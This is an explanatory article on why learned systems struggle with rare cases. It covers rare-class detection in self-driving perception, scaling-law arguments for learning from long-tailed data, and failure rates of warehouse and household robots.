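The metric stops penalising a "child" label on an adult, but a child labelled only as an adult still counts as missed in the child score. Yet Peri and colleagues introduced the metric because they consider that mistake better than not detecting the child at all.

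The gap matters for the original lidar-only CenterPoint, which scores 0.1 for children at all three levels. It could be either labelling almost every child as an adult or failing to detect them. Ma and colleagues report that it finds 95.5% of pedestrians as a group, which favours mislabelling, although adults probably dominate that figure too.

The class tree can also help in training. Peri and colleagues trained the detector to give each object three labels, so a stroller is also a "pedestrian" (its group in nuScenes) and an "object". This makes 22 possible labels: 18 classes, three groups and the root. The loss is:

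loss = sum of the 22 classification losses + 0.25 × error in the box

Each label is a separate yes-or-no decision, so a high score for "pedestrian" does not push down the score for "stroller". The network can then use visual features it learned from many adults to detect the few strollers. When the detector runs, the system keeps only the specific label. This training raised mAP from 39.2 to 40.4 and stroller AP from 4.3 to 8.7, but child AP stayed at 0.1.

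Changing how CenterPoint groups classes and removes overlapping boxes had a larger effect. The original version grouped classes of similar shape and deleted overlapping boxes within each group, so it could delete a "child" box that overlapped a more confident "adult" box. Handling all classes in one larger output layer and deleting overlaps only within each class raised mAP from 31.2 to 39.2.

### When a wrong label matters

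A wrong label is dangerous if it changes what the car does. A car must avoid both children and adults, so once a child is in the road, labelling the child as an adult may make little difference. The mistake matters more while the child is still on the pavement, because children are more likely to run into the road and a careful driver slows down early.

A police officer directing traffic can overrule a green light. If the software treats the officer as an ordinary pedestrian, the car may drive on when it should stop. The car has to understand what the officer is doing as well as label them correctly, because an officer buying a coffee is not directing traffic. The same is true of Koopman's construction worker. Mistaking an ambulance for a van is also serious if the car then fails to give way.

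Other confusions are mostly harmless. Traffic cones and barriers both mark space the car should stay out of, and a parked construction vehicle blocks the lane whether or not the detector calls it a truck. Strollers are a less clear case, because Peri and colleagues argue that detecting the adult pushing a stroller is not always enough, since a stroller can be unattended.

They did not test whether better labels lead to better driving. Peri even argues that in an evasive manoeuvre, knowing how something is moving matters more than knowing what it is, and devotes a later part of the thesis to estimating motion directly from lidar points.

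### Why lidar alone struggles with rare classes

Lidar captures an object's size and rough outline but not the colour of a uniform. Peri and colleagues argue that even people cannot recognise some small objects, such as strollers, from lidar points alone. According to Ma and colleagues, a lidar detector confuses objects with similar shapes, such as buses and trucks, adults and strollers, and adults and children.

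More lidar points help with some classes but not others. Ma and colleagues split each class's test objects into a half with few lidar points and a half with many. CenterPoint's AP for bicycles was 16.4 in the sparse half and 67.6 in the dense half. For police officers it was 0.0 and 0.4, and for children 0.3 and 1.5. Enough points reveal a bicycle's distinctive frame, but a police officer has the same outline as any other adult.

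These classes also have the fewest training examples, so shape cannot be the whole explanation. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, CenterPoint averages 30.2 on the rare classes, and on nuScenes it averages 3.5. Ma and colleagues think this is because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class. The comparison is rough because the two datasets have different classes, but it suggests much of the gap comes from a shortage of data.

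### Late fusion, step by step

Ma and colleagues trained separate camera and lidar detectors and combined only their outputs (late fusion), so that labels would come from the camera and positions from the lidar.

Training the camera detector separately also lets it learn from more data. A single network for both sensors needs paired camera and lidar recordings, but a camera detector can learn from any labelled photographs. COCO, a general image dataset from 2014, has 330,000 images covering 80 classes, while nuScenes has 144,000 images covering 23. Drawing 2D boxes on photographs is also much cheaper than drawing 3D boxes.

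Suppose a stroller is standing at the roadside. The method works as follows:

1. The lidar detector outputs a 3D box with the label "adult". The camera detector outputs a flat box with the label "stroller".
2. The system projects the 3D box onto the image, using the known positions of the sensors. It divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result is above a threshold, the boxes match.
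3. It discards camera boxes that have no match, because it has no reliable distance for them. It keeps unmatched lidar boxes but multiplies their confidence by 0.4.
4. If matched boxes have different labels, as here, it keeps the lidar detector's 3D box and the camera detector's label and confidence. The "adult" becomes a stroller.
5. If the labels agree, it combines the two confidence scores into one.

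The detectors' scores are not directly comparable, because lidar detectors tend to be underconfident. Before combining them, the system calibrates each score with the formula:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/τ))

Here z is the detector's raw score and τ is a setting that Ma and colleagues tuned for each class. If z and τ are both 1, the confidence is 73%. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises it to 88%.

The system then applies Bayes' rule. For a class c, the combined probability is proportional to:

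p(c given camera) × p(c given lidar) / p(c)

The last term, p(c), represents how common the class is. Suppose the camera detector gives "stroller" a probability of 60%, the lidar detector gives it 30%, and 1% of objects are strollers. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.01 = 18 for "stroller" and 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.99 = 0.28 for "anything else", so the combined probability of a stroller is about 98%. The lidar score of 30% is strong evidence because it is thirty times the base rate. In practice, Ma and colleagues tuned p(c) to maximise AP.

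The formula assumes that the two detectors' scores are independent for a given class. This is doubtful for a stroller half hidden behind a van, because neither sensor detects the stroller well.

Matching on the image was the most important choice. Matching in 3D instead requires estimating a distance for each camera box. If that estimate is off by 10% for a stroller 40 metres away, the box will be four metres from the stroller's true position and might match the wrong object or nothing. With the same two detectors, switching from 3D to image matching raised mAP from 42.9 to 57.0.

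### How much late fusion helps

The version of the method in Peri's thesis scores 51.4 mAP, 5.9 more than BEVFusion, the best earlier system in the comparison. On the rarest group, the score rises from 12.8 to 20.0, an increase of 56%, though Ma and colleagues describe it as nearly doubling earlier performance. The method's AP is higher than that of DeepInteraction, another single-network system, by 27.3 points for pushable-pullable objects, 25.2 for construction workers and 6.8 for strollers.

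In a 2026 revision of their paper, Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector with a stronger one, Co-DINO, and reached 57.0 mAP. They compare this with 54.6 for FOMO-3D, a 2025 system that uses large pretrained vision models, and 47.1 for CCF, a 2026 fusion method. The table gives the revised system's AP for all 18 classes.

| Class | Group | CenterPoint (lidar) | CMT (single network) | Late fusion |
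|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Many | 88.1 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Adult | Many | 86.3 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Traffic cone | Many | 72.7 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Barrier | Many | 72.4 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| Truck | Many | 62.7 | 65.2 | 68.1 |
| Bus | Medium | 70.8 | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| Motorcycle | Medium | 62.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Bicycle | Medium | 48.5 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| Trailer | Medium | 40.2 | 46.5 | 49.4 |
| Pushable-pullable | Medium | 32.7 | 34.1 | 57.2 |
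| Construction vehicle | Medium | 24.5 | 36.9 | 40.0 |
| Construction worker | Medium | 22.2 | 34.4 | 63.9 |
| Emergency vehicle | Few | 10.3 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Stroller | Few | 4.3 | 0.9 | 45.4 |
| Debris | Few | 4.3 | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| Police officer | Few | 1.8 | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| Child | Few | 0.1 | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| Personal mobility | Few | 0.1 | 4.1 | 42.3 |

Despite the gains, the rarest group still averages 29.2, compared with 80.7 for the most common group. Ma and colleagues suggest that children remain difficult because a small child close to the camera looks much like a tall adult further away.

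Late fusion can relabel or filter the lidar detector's detections, but it cannot add new ones. In one failure that Ma and colleagues show, the camera detector finds heavily hidden cars that the lidar detector misses, and the system discards the camera's detections. In another, the lidar detector labels a police officer as an adult and the camera detector labels the officer as a construction worker, so the final label is wrong too.

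The method also depends on knowing exactly how the sensors are aligned. When Ma and colleagues added random errors of about one degree to the assumed alignment, its mAP fell from 57.0 to 54.3, while CMT's score barely changed.

Distance is a bigger problem. The revised system scores 37.0 on children and 18.7 on police officers within 30 metres, but only 1.5 and 0.0 beyond that. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, according to the Highway Code, so the system may recognise an officer too late to obey a signal to stop.

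The system also takes 360 milliseconds per scene on the hardware Ma and colleagues used, and a car at 70 mph travels 11 metres in that time. They point out that neither their method nor its rivals were built to run in real time. Speed matters less for searching recorded drives for rare events, another use Peri has in mind.

### What the scores leave out

nuScenes contains so few rare objects that the scores for them are unstable. CMT and DeepInteraction have almost the same mAP, 44.4 and 43.7, but CMT scores 0.9 on strollers and DeepInteraction scores 30.9. The number of annotations also overstates the variety, because the recordings are continuous and the same stroller can appear in many consecutive frames. In addition, the official test set does not cover all 18 classes, so both studies report results on the validation set. Researchers often use that set to adjust their methods, which can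 make scores look better than they would on new recordings.

The benchmark scores only 18 classes chosen in advance, so it does not measure how well a detector finds any other object, however dangerous. The score for a broad class can also hide poor performance on its rarer members. A detector could do well on pushable-pullable objects by recognising bins and still miss most shopping carts. KITTI and Waymo's public dataset are even more limited. Each labels only three common classes, so Ma and colleagues could not use them.

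AP also doesn't measure danger. Within a class, missing a child directly in front of the car lowers AP as much as missing one behind a fence 40 metres away. Across classes, a one-point gain in AP on traffic cones raises mAP as much as a one-point gain on children. Two detectors with the same AP can also behave differently at the single confidence threshold that a car uses. One might miss more children, while the other might make the car brake more often for children who are not there.

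## Why does a learned system need so much data to learn a rare case?

A learned system needs a lot of data to learn a rare case, partly because the case seldom appears and partly because training on common cases can outweigh what the system learns from the rare one. Mathematical models of learning quantify both effects. These models are far simpler than real street scenes, but they help explain why doubling a fleet's mileage may barely reduce its errors.

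### Waiting for a case to appear

Suppose engineers rank every kind of driving situation from the commonest to the rarest. In many kinds of data, frequency falls as a power of rank. This is a Zipf distribution, after the linguist George Zipf, who observed that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The i-th commonest situation then has probability:

p = i^(−β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how quickly they fall. If β is 2, the tenth situation on the list is 100 times rarer than the first. If β is 1.25, it is only 18 times rarer. A smaller β therefore means a heavier tail, with more of the total probability far down the list. For an endless list, β must be greater than 1.

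Assume that a system handles a situation correctly once its training data contains one example of it, and never before. Its error rate is then the chance that the next situation is of a kind it has not seen:

1. After T examples, a situation with probability p has appeared about pT times. Situations with p well above 1/T have probably appeared, and those with p well below 1/T probably have not.
2. The boundary lies where i^(−β) is about 1/T, which is at a rank of about T^(1/β).
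3. The total probability of everything beyond rank i is proportional to i^(−(β−1)).
4. Putting the boundary rank into that expression gives an unseen probability proportional to T^(−(β−1)/β).

The exponent is 0.5 if β is 2, and 0.2 if β is 1.25. With the constants included, unseen kinds make up about 0.07% of situations after a million examples if β is 2, and about 7% if β is 1.25. A thousand times more data reduces the 7% only to 1.7%.

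Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, derive the same law and show that the exponent stays the same when a system needs more than one example to learn a situation. A system that needs 100 sightings of each situation needs about 100 times as much data to reach a given error rate as one that needs a single sighting, but halving the error rate multiplies the data needed by the same factor for both.

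In *How Rare Events Shape the Learning Curves of Hierarchical Data*, Kang, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) found this exponent in trained networks. They generated artificial data in which fixed rules expand a class label into parts and each part into smaller parts, roughly as a roadworks scene contains a worker who holds a sign. At one level, they made the frequency of the k-th most common rule proportional to k^(−(1+a)), so some rules were much rarer than others. Their a is β − 1, so their exponent a/(1+a) equals (β−1)/β. The measured error of convolutional networks, a standard type of image-recognition network, closely followed the prediction.

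The layers of rules greatly increased the number of examples needed for learning but did not change the exponent. According to Kang and colleagues, a rule with frequency f takes about n × m^(L−1) / f examples to learn, where n is the number of classes, m is the number of rules per part and L is the number of levels. With 10 classes, 10 rules per part and three levels, a rule that applies one time in 1,000 takes about a million examples. A system that could learn the rule from seeing it once would need about a thousand.

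### When common cases drown out rare ones

If each example affected only what the system learned about its own situation, coverage would be the only limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that end-to-end driving models need more data than coverage alone would require, because common situations often have several right answers. Both work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

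At a junction where half the drivers turn left and half turn right, a model that gives each turn a probability of 50% is already as accurate as it can be. But each recording contains only one of the turns, so each training step still nudges the model towards left or right. These nudges cancel on average but not exactly, and the remainder disturbs what the model has learned about rare situations.

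The argument concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's weights slightly after each example, or small batch of examples, in the direction that reduces the loss. For a rare situation with probability p, it runs as follows:

1. After T examples, the situation has appeared about pT times. Each appearance pushes the weights in the same direction, so the signal grows in proportion to pT.
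2. The nudges from ambiguous common scenes behave like coin flips. In T flips, the gap between heads and tails is typically about √T. If the input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each nudge falls in the one direction that matters for the rare situation, so the noise grows as √(T/d).
3. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore p × √(Td).
4. The network learns the situation reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires T to be about 1/(d × p²).

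Suppose p is one in a million and d is 1,000. After a million examples, the signal is 1 and the noise is about 32. The signal matches the noise only after a billion examples, when the situation has appeared 1,000 times. A situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. For situations more common than 1/d, the formula gives less than one sighting, so coverage is the stricter limit.

The error rate is again the total probability of all situations still too rare to learn. At an error rate of ε, the rarest situation the system can learn has a probability p proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this into step 4 shows that the error falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), with half the exponent for coverage alone. The table shows how much more data each limit requires.

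| Tail | Limit | Exponent | Data to halve the error | Data to cut the error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | Coverage | 0.5 | 4 times | 10⁴ times |
| β = 2 | Signal to noise | 0.25 | 16 times | 10⁸ times |
| β = 1.25 | Coverage | 0.2 | 32 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| β = 1.25 | Signal to noise | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10²⁰ times |

If a dataset starts with one hour of driving, a million cars recording around the clock would take about 14 months to expand it to 10¹⁰ hours and 11 billion years to expand it to 10²⁰ hours.

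### From a constructed network to a car

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive these figures for a network with one hidden layer that they constructed for the purpose. Nine in ten of its examples are of a single common type, with two equally likely labels, and the rest are rare examples whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. They do not report training the network. They conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse, because noise would compound from layer to layer. Kang and colleagues trained deep networks that achieved the coverage exponent, but their data had no ambiguous labels, so the result does not show whether the conjecture is correct.

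Zou and colleagues provide some support for the smaller exponent, which they reach in a model without ambiguous labels. The network improves on a situation only when that situation appears, and each appearance of a rare situation corrects less of the error. Both the number of corrections and their size are roughly proportional to p, so learning takes about 1/p² steps. In a simulation, they estimated the exponent at 2.03.

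Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the obstacle as "fundamental information-theoretic limits", a stronger claim than their derivation supports. Each rare example in their construction has only one correct label. A program that stored every rare example and looked them up later would need to see each one only once, and its error would fall at the rate at which its data covered the rare examples. The training method creates the need for data beyond that, so a different method might avoid it.

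The argument also applies better to choosing an action than to recognising an object. Two drivers can reasonably take different paths through a junction, but there is only one correct answer to whether a roadside object is a stroller. Annotators make mistakes, especially with distant objects, but most detector labels are much less ambiguous than a choice of route. Detectors may therefore be closer to the coverage limit than end-to-end models that learn by imitation.

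The value of β for driving is unknown, and 1.25 is only an example. To show that learning can be this slow, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla law, which describes how the loss of large language models falls as they train on more text, and give its exponent as less than 0.1. But Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced the law in 2022, fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove. With that exponent, a hundredfold cut takes about 14 million times as much data, far less than 10²⁰ times.

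Even a correct exponent for language might depend little on rare cases. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) extended the earlier work on artificial data from classification to predicting the next symbol in a sequence, which is how language models learn. In this setting, the exponent depended on the hierarchy and no longer on the frequencies of rare rules. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) then predicted the exponents of small language models from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much additional context reduces uncertainty about the next word. These predictions did not use word frequencies, yet they closely matched the exponents measured on children's stories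 and Wikipedia articles.

Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In the article, the company warns against relying on more data for end-to-end driving, and ends by directing readers to Meteor, its own answer to the problem. This interest doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to look closely at the assumptions used to apply the algebra to cars.

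### Changing how the network learns

SGD changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the loss. Because the loss is an average over all examples, a rare case contributes little to the gradient. Sign descent, an alternative to SGD, keeps only the direction of each change and moves every weight by the same amount. If the gradients for two weights are 0.5 and 0.0005, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second, whereas sign descent moves them equally. Adam, the standard choice for training language models, behaves somewhat like sign descent because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

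Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that plain gradient descent reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly than on frequent ones, and that the gap is smaller with Adam and sign descent. They reproduced the effect in image-recognition networks and linear models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a small language model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Every optimiser they tried learned the biographies of the frequent people almost perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent did poorly on the rare ones, Adam did better, and Muon, a newer optimiser that balances its updates across a whole matrix of weights, did best.

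In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared gradient descent with the Muon optimizer in a simple model that stores facts. Without label noise, the loss under gradient descent on a fact with frequency p is about 1/(pT) after T training steps, so a fact 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as many steps to reach the same loss. With label noise and fact frequencies that follow a Zipf distribution with exponent β, they proved that the loss under gradient descent falls no faster than T^(−(1−1/β)), or T^(−0.2) for β = 1.25. Under Muon, it falls roughly as T^(−2). Each step uses the exact average over all the data, so the faster rate saves computation but does not reduce the number of recordings a company needs before a rare scene turns up.

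Sign descent does not always help. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a model that predicts each word from the one before. Word frequencies have an exponent of about 1, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give 2 as typical of language. With an exponent of 1, Kunstner and Bach found that sign descent could be about 100 times faster than gradient descent for a vocabulary of realistic size. For exponents above 1, where the 10²⁰ figure arises, sign descent scaled worse than gradient descent as the vocabulary grew. Their analysis left out sampling noise. Yadav, Xie and colleagues (2025) included it in *Provable Benefit of SignGD* and found that it can obscure sign descent's advantage in their guarantees, though larger batches reduce the problem.

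*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to Mobileye's argument, because in its model each example is new and label noise dominates. The model fits a weighted sum of fixed features, and its error falls as a power of the amount of data. On easy tasks, sign descent and SGD improve at the same rate. On the hardest tasks, where more of the answer depends on weak features, sign descent doubles the exponent. If the exponent goes from 0.1 to 0.2, a hundredfold cut in error takes 10¹⁰ times as much data instead of 10²⁰ times.

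These studies show that a limit derived for plain SGD does not apply to all learning methods. They do not prove that Adam or sign descent would overcome the limit in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model, because they use different models. Gaps in coverage are harder to overcome, because no optimiser can extract information from scenes that were never recorded.

### What the average rewards

Because training minimises the average loss, a rare case also has little influence on the resulting model. Even ordinary manoeuvres are unevenly represented in driving data. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained models on up to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The cars kept to their lane in 91.8% of the data, turned in 5.2% and changed lanes in 3%.

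If the loss per example were the same for all three manoeuvres, cutting the loss on lane changes by 10% would lower the average loss by 0.3%, the same as cutting the loss on lane keeping by a third of one per cent. Hand-held stop signs are much rarer than lane changes, so they affect the average far less. Collecting more ordinary driving data keeps the same proportions, so engineers often add rare scenes deliberately. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises a study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that this works better than adding scenes at random.

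### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also get a rare scene right in training without learning anything about it. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. For example, when the car ahead slows down, a driving model is nearly always right to slow down too, whether the reason is a red light, a police officer or a fallen branch. A model that copies the car ahead can therefore achieve a low loss without recognising any of them. It fails when its own car is first in the queue, or when the driver ahead makes a mistake.

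Shortcuts reduce the number of examples that teach a model a rare case. Suppose the recordings contain 100 stops at hand-held signs, and in 95 of them another car has already stopped in front. A model that copies the car in front gets those 95 right, so only the other five do much to teach it what the sign means. Useful examples are therefore 20 times rarer than the sign. The model needs 20 times as much data if coverage is the limit, or 400 times as much if the signal-to-noise argument holds, because the requirement then grows with the inverse square of the examples' frequency (1/p²).

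A car's own recent motion is another cue that a model can rely on too much, because a car that has been braking for a second will probably keep braking. Naumann and colleagues left past motion out of their model's inputs so that it would have to rely mainly on the current camera images. They kept the current speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), so the model still had some information about recent motion. Leaving out such inputs also removes information that a good driver uses.

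### Combinations multiply faster than data

Many rare scenes are unusual combinations of familiar things, and the probability of a combination shrinks quickly with each added feature. If two independent features each occur in one scene in 10,000, they occur together in one scene in 100 million. With a third such feature, it is one in a trillion. Real combinations can be much more common than this because features on the road are often related. Construction workers and temporary signs, for instance, tend to appear together. Even so, recording every combination would take any fleet too long.

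A model that can learn the parts and how they fit together does not need to see every combination. The artificial data of Kang and colleagues gives an idea of how many fewer examples it could need. With 10 classes, 10 equally common rules per part and three levels, in which each part splits in two, the data has 100 million possible inputs. They estimate that a deep network needs about 10,000 examples. Adding a fourth level raises the number of possible inputs to 10¹⁶, but the estimated number of examples rises to only about 100,000.

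Real streets are less regular than this artificial data, where the same rules apply everywhere and a group of small parts always identifies the larger part it came from. In Koopman's stop sign example, a model that has learned "person", "pole" and "stop sign" separately still has to learn what it means when the person is holding the pole up, and that relation is also rare.

### Why a single example is worth memorising

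Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that when data has a long tail of rare cases, a model must memorise some of its training data to get close to the best possible accuracy. Engineers usually try to prevent memorisation because they want the model to learn patterns that carry over to new data. By Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. The memorisation score is the difference between the chances of a correct answer in the two cases. If the chance is 90% with the example in the training data and 20% without it, the score is 0.7.

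Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "pedestrian", for instance, might include people in wheelchairs, people carrying ladders and people in animal costumes. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In a long-tailed dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once.
2. Some of these are atypical but not extremely rare, with a frequency of around 1/n. Others are outliers that the system will almost certainly never meet again.
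3. If the rest of the data does not reveal the right label, the model can get an atypical subpopulation right only by memorising its one example. This reduces the overall error by about 1/n.
4. Memorising an outlier brings almost no benefit.
5. From one example, no learner can tell which of the two it has.

The learner therefore has to memorise both kinds. Memorising any one example reduces the error only slightly, but there are many such examples. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and frequencies proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds 0.47/n to the expected error, where n is the number of examples. Fitting none of them would raise the expected error by about 7 percentage points. For comparison, the lowest achievable error in this case, with ten equally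 common classes, is about 15%.

The argument depends on step 3. If a model can correctly classify a person carrying a ladder based on other pedestrians, it doesn't need to memorise that example. Memorising the example also helps only if it makes the model more likely to recognise similar inputs, such as another person with a ladder. Feldman shows that memorising has this effect in some simple kinds of model and considers it likely in deep networks.

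Memorising also takes repetition, and training on large driving datasets involves little of it. Naumann and colleagues went through their smallest dataset, of 16 hours, 20 times during training. They went through their largest, of 8,192 hours, only twice, so a scene that occurred once in it influenced the model only two times.

Techniques that limit memorisation, such as compressing a model to run on a smaller computer, therefore tend to reduce accuracy more on rare subpopulations than on common ones. Memorisation is also risky, because a single example provides no way to check whether its label is correct. If an annotator has marked the only ladder-carrier in the data as debris, a model that fits its data closely will learn that label.

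## How do rare cases show up in robots that handle objects?

In robots that handle objects, rare cases mostly show up as items that the robot drops, jams, damages or can't locate. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from an Amazon warehouse. A robot tried to shelve a soft toy wrapped in a plastic bag. The toy caught on the edge of the shelf, bent downwards and slid to the floor. It was so soft that the robot's force and position readings gave little sign of the problem.

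### What is rare in a kitchen or a warehouse

Transparent and shiny objects cause trouble because many robots measure distance with a pair of cameras. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from how far the point shifts between them:

distance = f × b / shift

Here f is the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the cameras. Suppose f is 600 pixels and b is 5 cm. A mug 50 cm away shifts by 60 pixels. If a drinking glass stands there instead, the software may match the wallpaper behind it, which is 60 cm away and shifts by 50 pixels. It then reports nothing nearer than 60 cm, and the arm drives the gripper into the glass. A polished pan causes a similar error, because the software matches points in a reflection. Depth cameras that project their own infrared light also need a surface that scatters the light back.

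The shelves in Amazon's warehouse have semi-transparent elastic bands across the front of each bin, which cause errors in ready-made 3D software. Hudson and colleagues trained their depth model to estimate depth behind the bands. The robot still had trouble with a clear plastic blister pack that was partly hidden behind the lip of a bin. When the robot pushed the contents of the bin together to make room, the pack's uneven surface jammed them.

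Clutter makes all of this harder. In ten laboratory rounds, the robot in *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* (2026) retrieved an average of 68% of the objects in a bin. It came second in a 2025 competition, where it picked 2, 1 and 11 objects in three trials, though program errors spoiled the two low-scoring trials. The team lists object recognition, transparent objects and gripper design as areas to improve.

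Unfamiliar appliances are difficult even for large general models. *Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning* (2026) tested how well VLMs locate the parts of appliances in images. GPT-5 scored an mAP of 8.6 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.6. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Familiar objects can also be in an unfamiliar state. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentions an inside-out garment, an ingredient that didn't stay in a scoop and a manufacturing part that landed in the wrong position. According to Epoch AI, the company's robot takes about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, but about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

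There is less evidence about people and pets getting in the way. Physical Intelligence has published videos of people interfering with its robots, but these don't measure how often the robots cope. Amazon avoids the problem by running Vulcan, its robot for picking and stowing items, in an area without people.

### A hundred thousand attempts to fill a shelf

Hudson and colleagues describe a robot that works in a warehouse with more than a million different products. A worker first checks each item for damage and holds back unsuitable ones, such as liquids. The robot grips the item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, pushes the contents of a bin aside with a thin metal plank if necessary, and feeds the item into the gap. Human observers labelled the outcomes of 100,000 attempts.

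| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After pushing items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Unproductive: the item stays safely in the gripper | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defect: something falls, breaks or sits badly | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |

The robot succeeded much less often when it had to move other objects first. Most defects were falls, which occurred in 3.77% of all attempts, while damage occurred in 0.24%.

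Elastic bands were the leading cause of falls. In 4.8% of attempts the robot did not open them fully, and a band could catch the item and fling it back out. The robot went ahead because 60% of these attempts still succeeded. Books accounted for 14% of the damage, typically because their pages hit a neighbouring item and folded back. Books are common in this warehouse, so some difficult objects are not part of the long tail.

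In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At the defect rate in the table, a robot working at that speed causes a defect about every five minutes. Hudson and colleagues conclude that expanding the system depends on reducing defects, because a person has to deal with each fall or breakage, whereas an unproductive attempt only wastes time. The results would probably be worse without the worker who screens the items. Amazon designed the system for only 80% of the warehouse's stock.

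*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) reports a week-long test of another Amazon system, which lifts items with suction cups. Over about 17,000 attempts, a model that predicts whether a pick will succeed could potentially cut dropped items by 41% and mispicks by 38%, but lifts of several items at once by only 2%. These reductions are relative to an earlier method, so the robot's failure rate can't be calculated from them.

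Based on interviews with roboticists, Epoch AI estimates that warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, which is much higher than Amazon's own count. The estimate also covers robots that unload cardboard boxes, which is an easier job, and the roboticists may not count an attempt as a failure if the robot keeps hold of the item and tries again. But even if unproductive attempts don't count, Amazon's 4.83% defect rate is too high for 99% reliability. Amazon's robots may have improved since early 2025.

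Laundry robots also do best when the items are uniform. Epoch AI reports that a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its π0.6 model later ran a robot at a commercial laundry autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, the robot would not be autonomous for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A company that packs orders with the same model told Physical Intelligence that its success rate had risen, but it still employs a team to intervene remotely.

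### Homes the robot has never seen

A robot in a new home may face unfamiliar rooms, objects and chores, and tests differ in which of these they vary. Physical Intelligence described its household models in *π0.5* (2025) and *π0.7* (2026). Figure, which makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026.

| Model | What was new | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
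| π0.5 | Kinds of object | Putting the requested object in the right place | 94% |
| π0.7 | The task, or the pairing of task and robot | Completing the task | Mostly 60–80% |
| Helix 2.5 | Homes and objects | Completing the whole chore without a safety intervention | 56% |

Physical Intelligence also tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, with ten trials of each chore. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The robots succeeded consistently at putting away dishes, clothes and other items. They kept having trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes an arm blocked the camera's view of the spill it was meant to wipe.

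To find out how much variety matters, the company trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well in mock homes as a version trained on those same homes.

Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π0.5* (2025), reports 94% success on unfamiliar kinds of object and 83% on familiar kinds, so the two tests were probably not equally hard. The company's ablations, which removed parts of the training data, are more informative. Removing images and text from the web lowered success on unfamiliar objects from 94% to 74% but barely changed success on familiar ones. Removing data from stationary robots in other homes lowered success on unfamiliar objects to 31%. The robot seems to need the web data to recognise a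 new object and the robot data to handle it.

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions. The company also tried chores for which it had collected no robot data, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The model could not do this from a single request, but could when a person told it each step, such as "open the air fryer". Engineers then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person.

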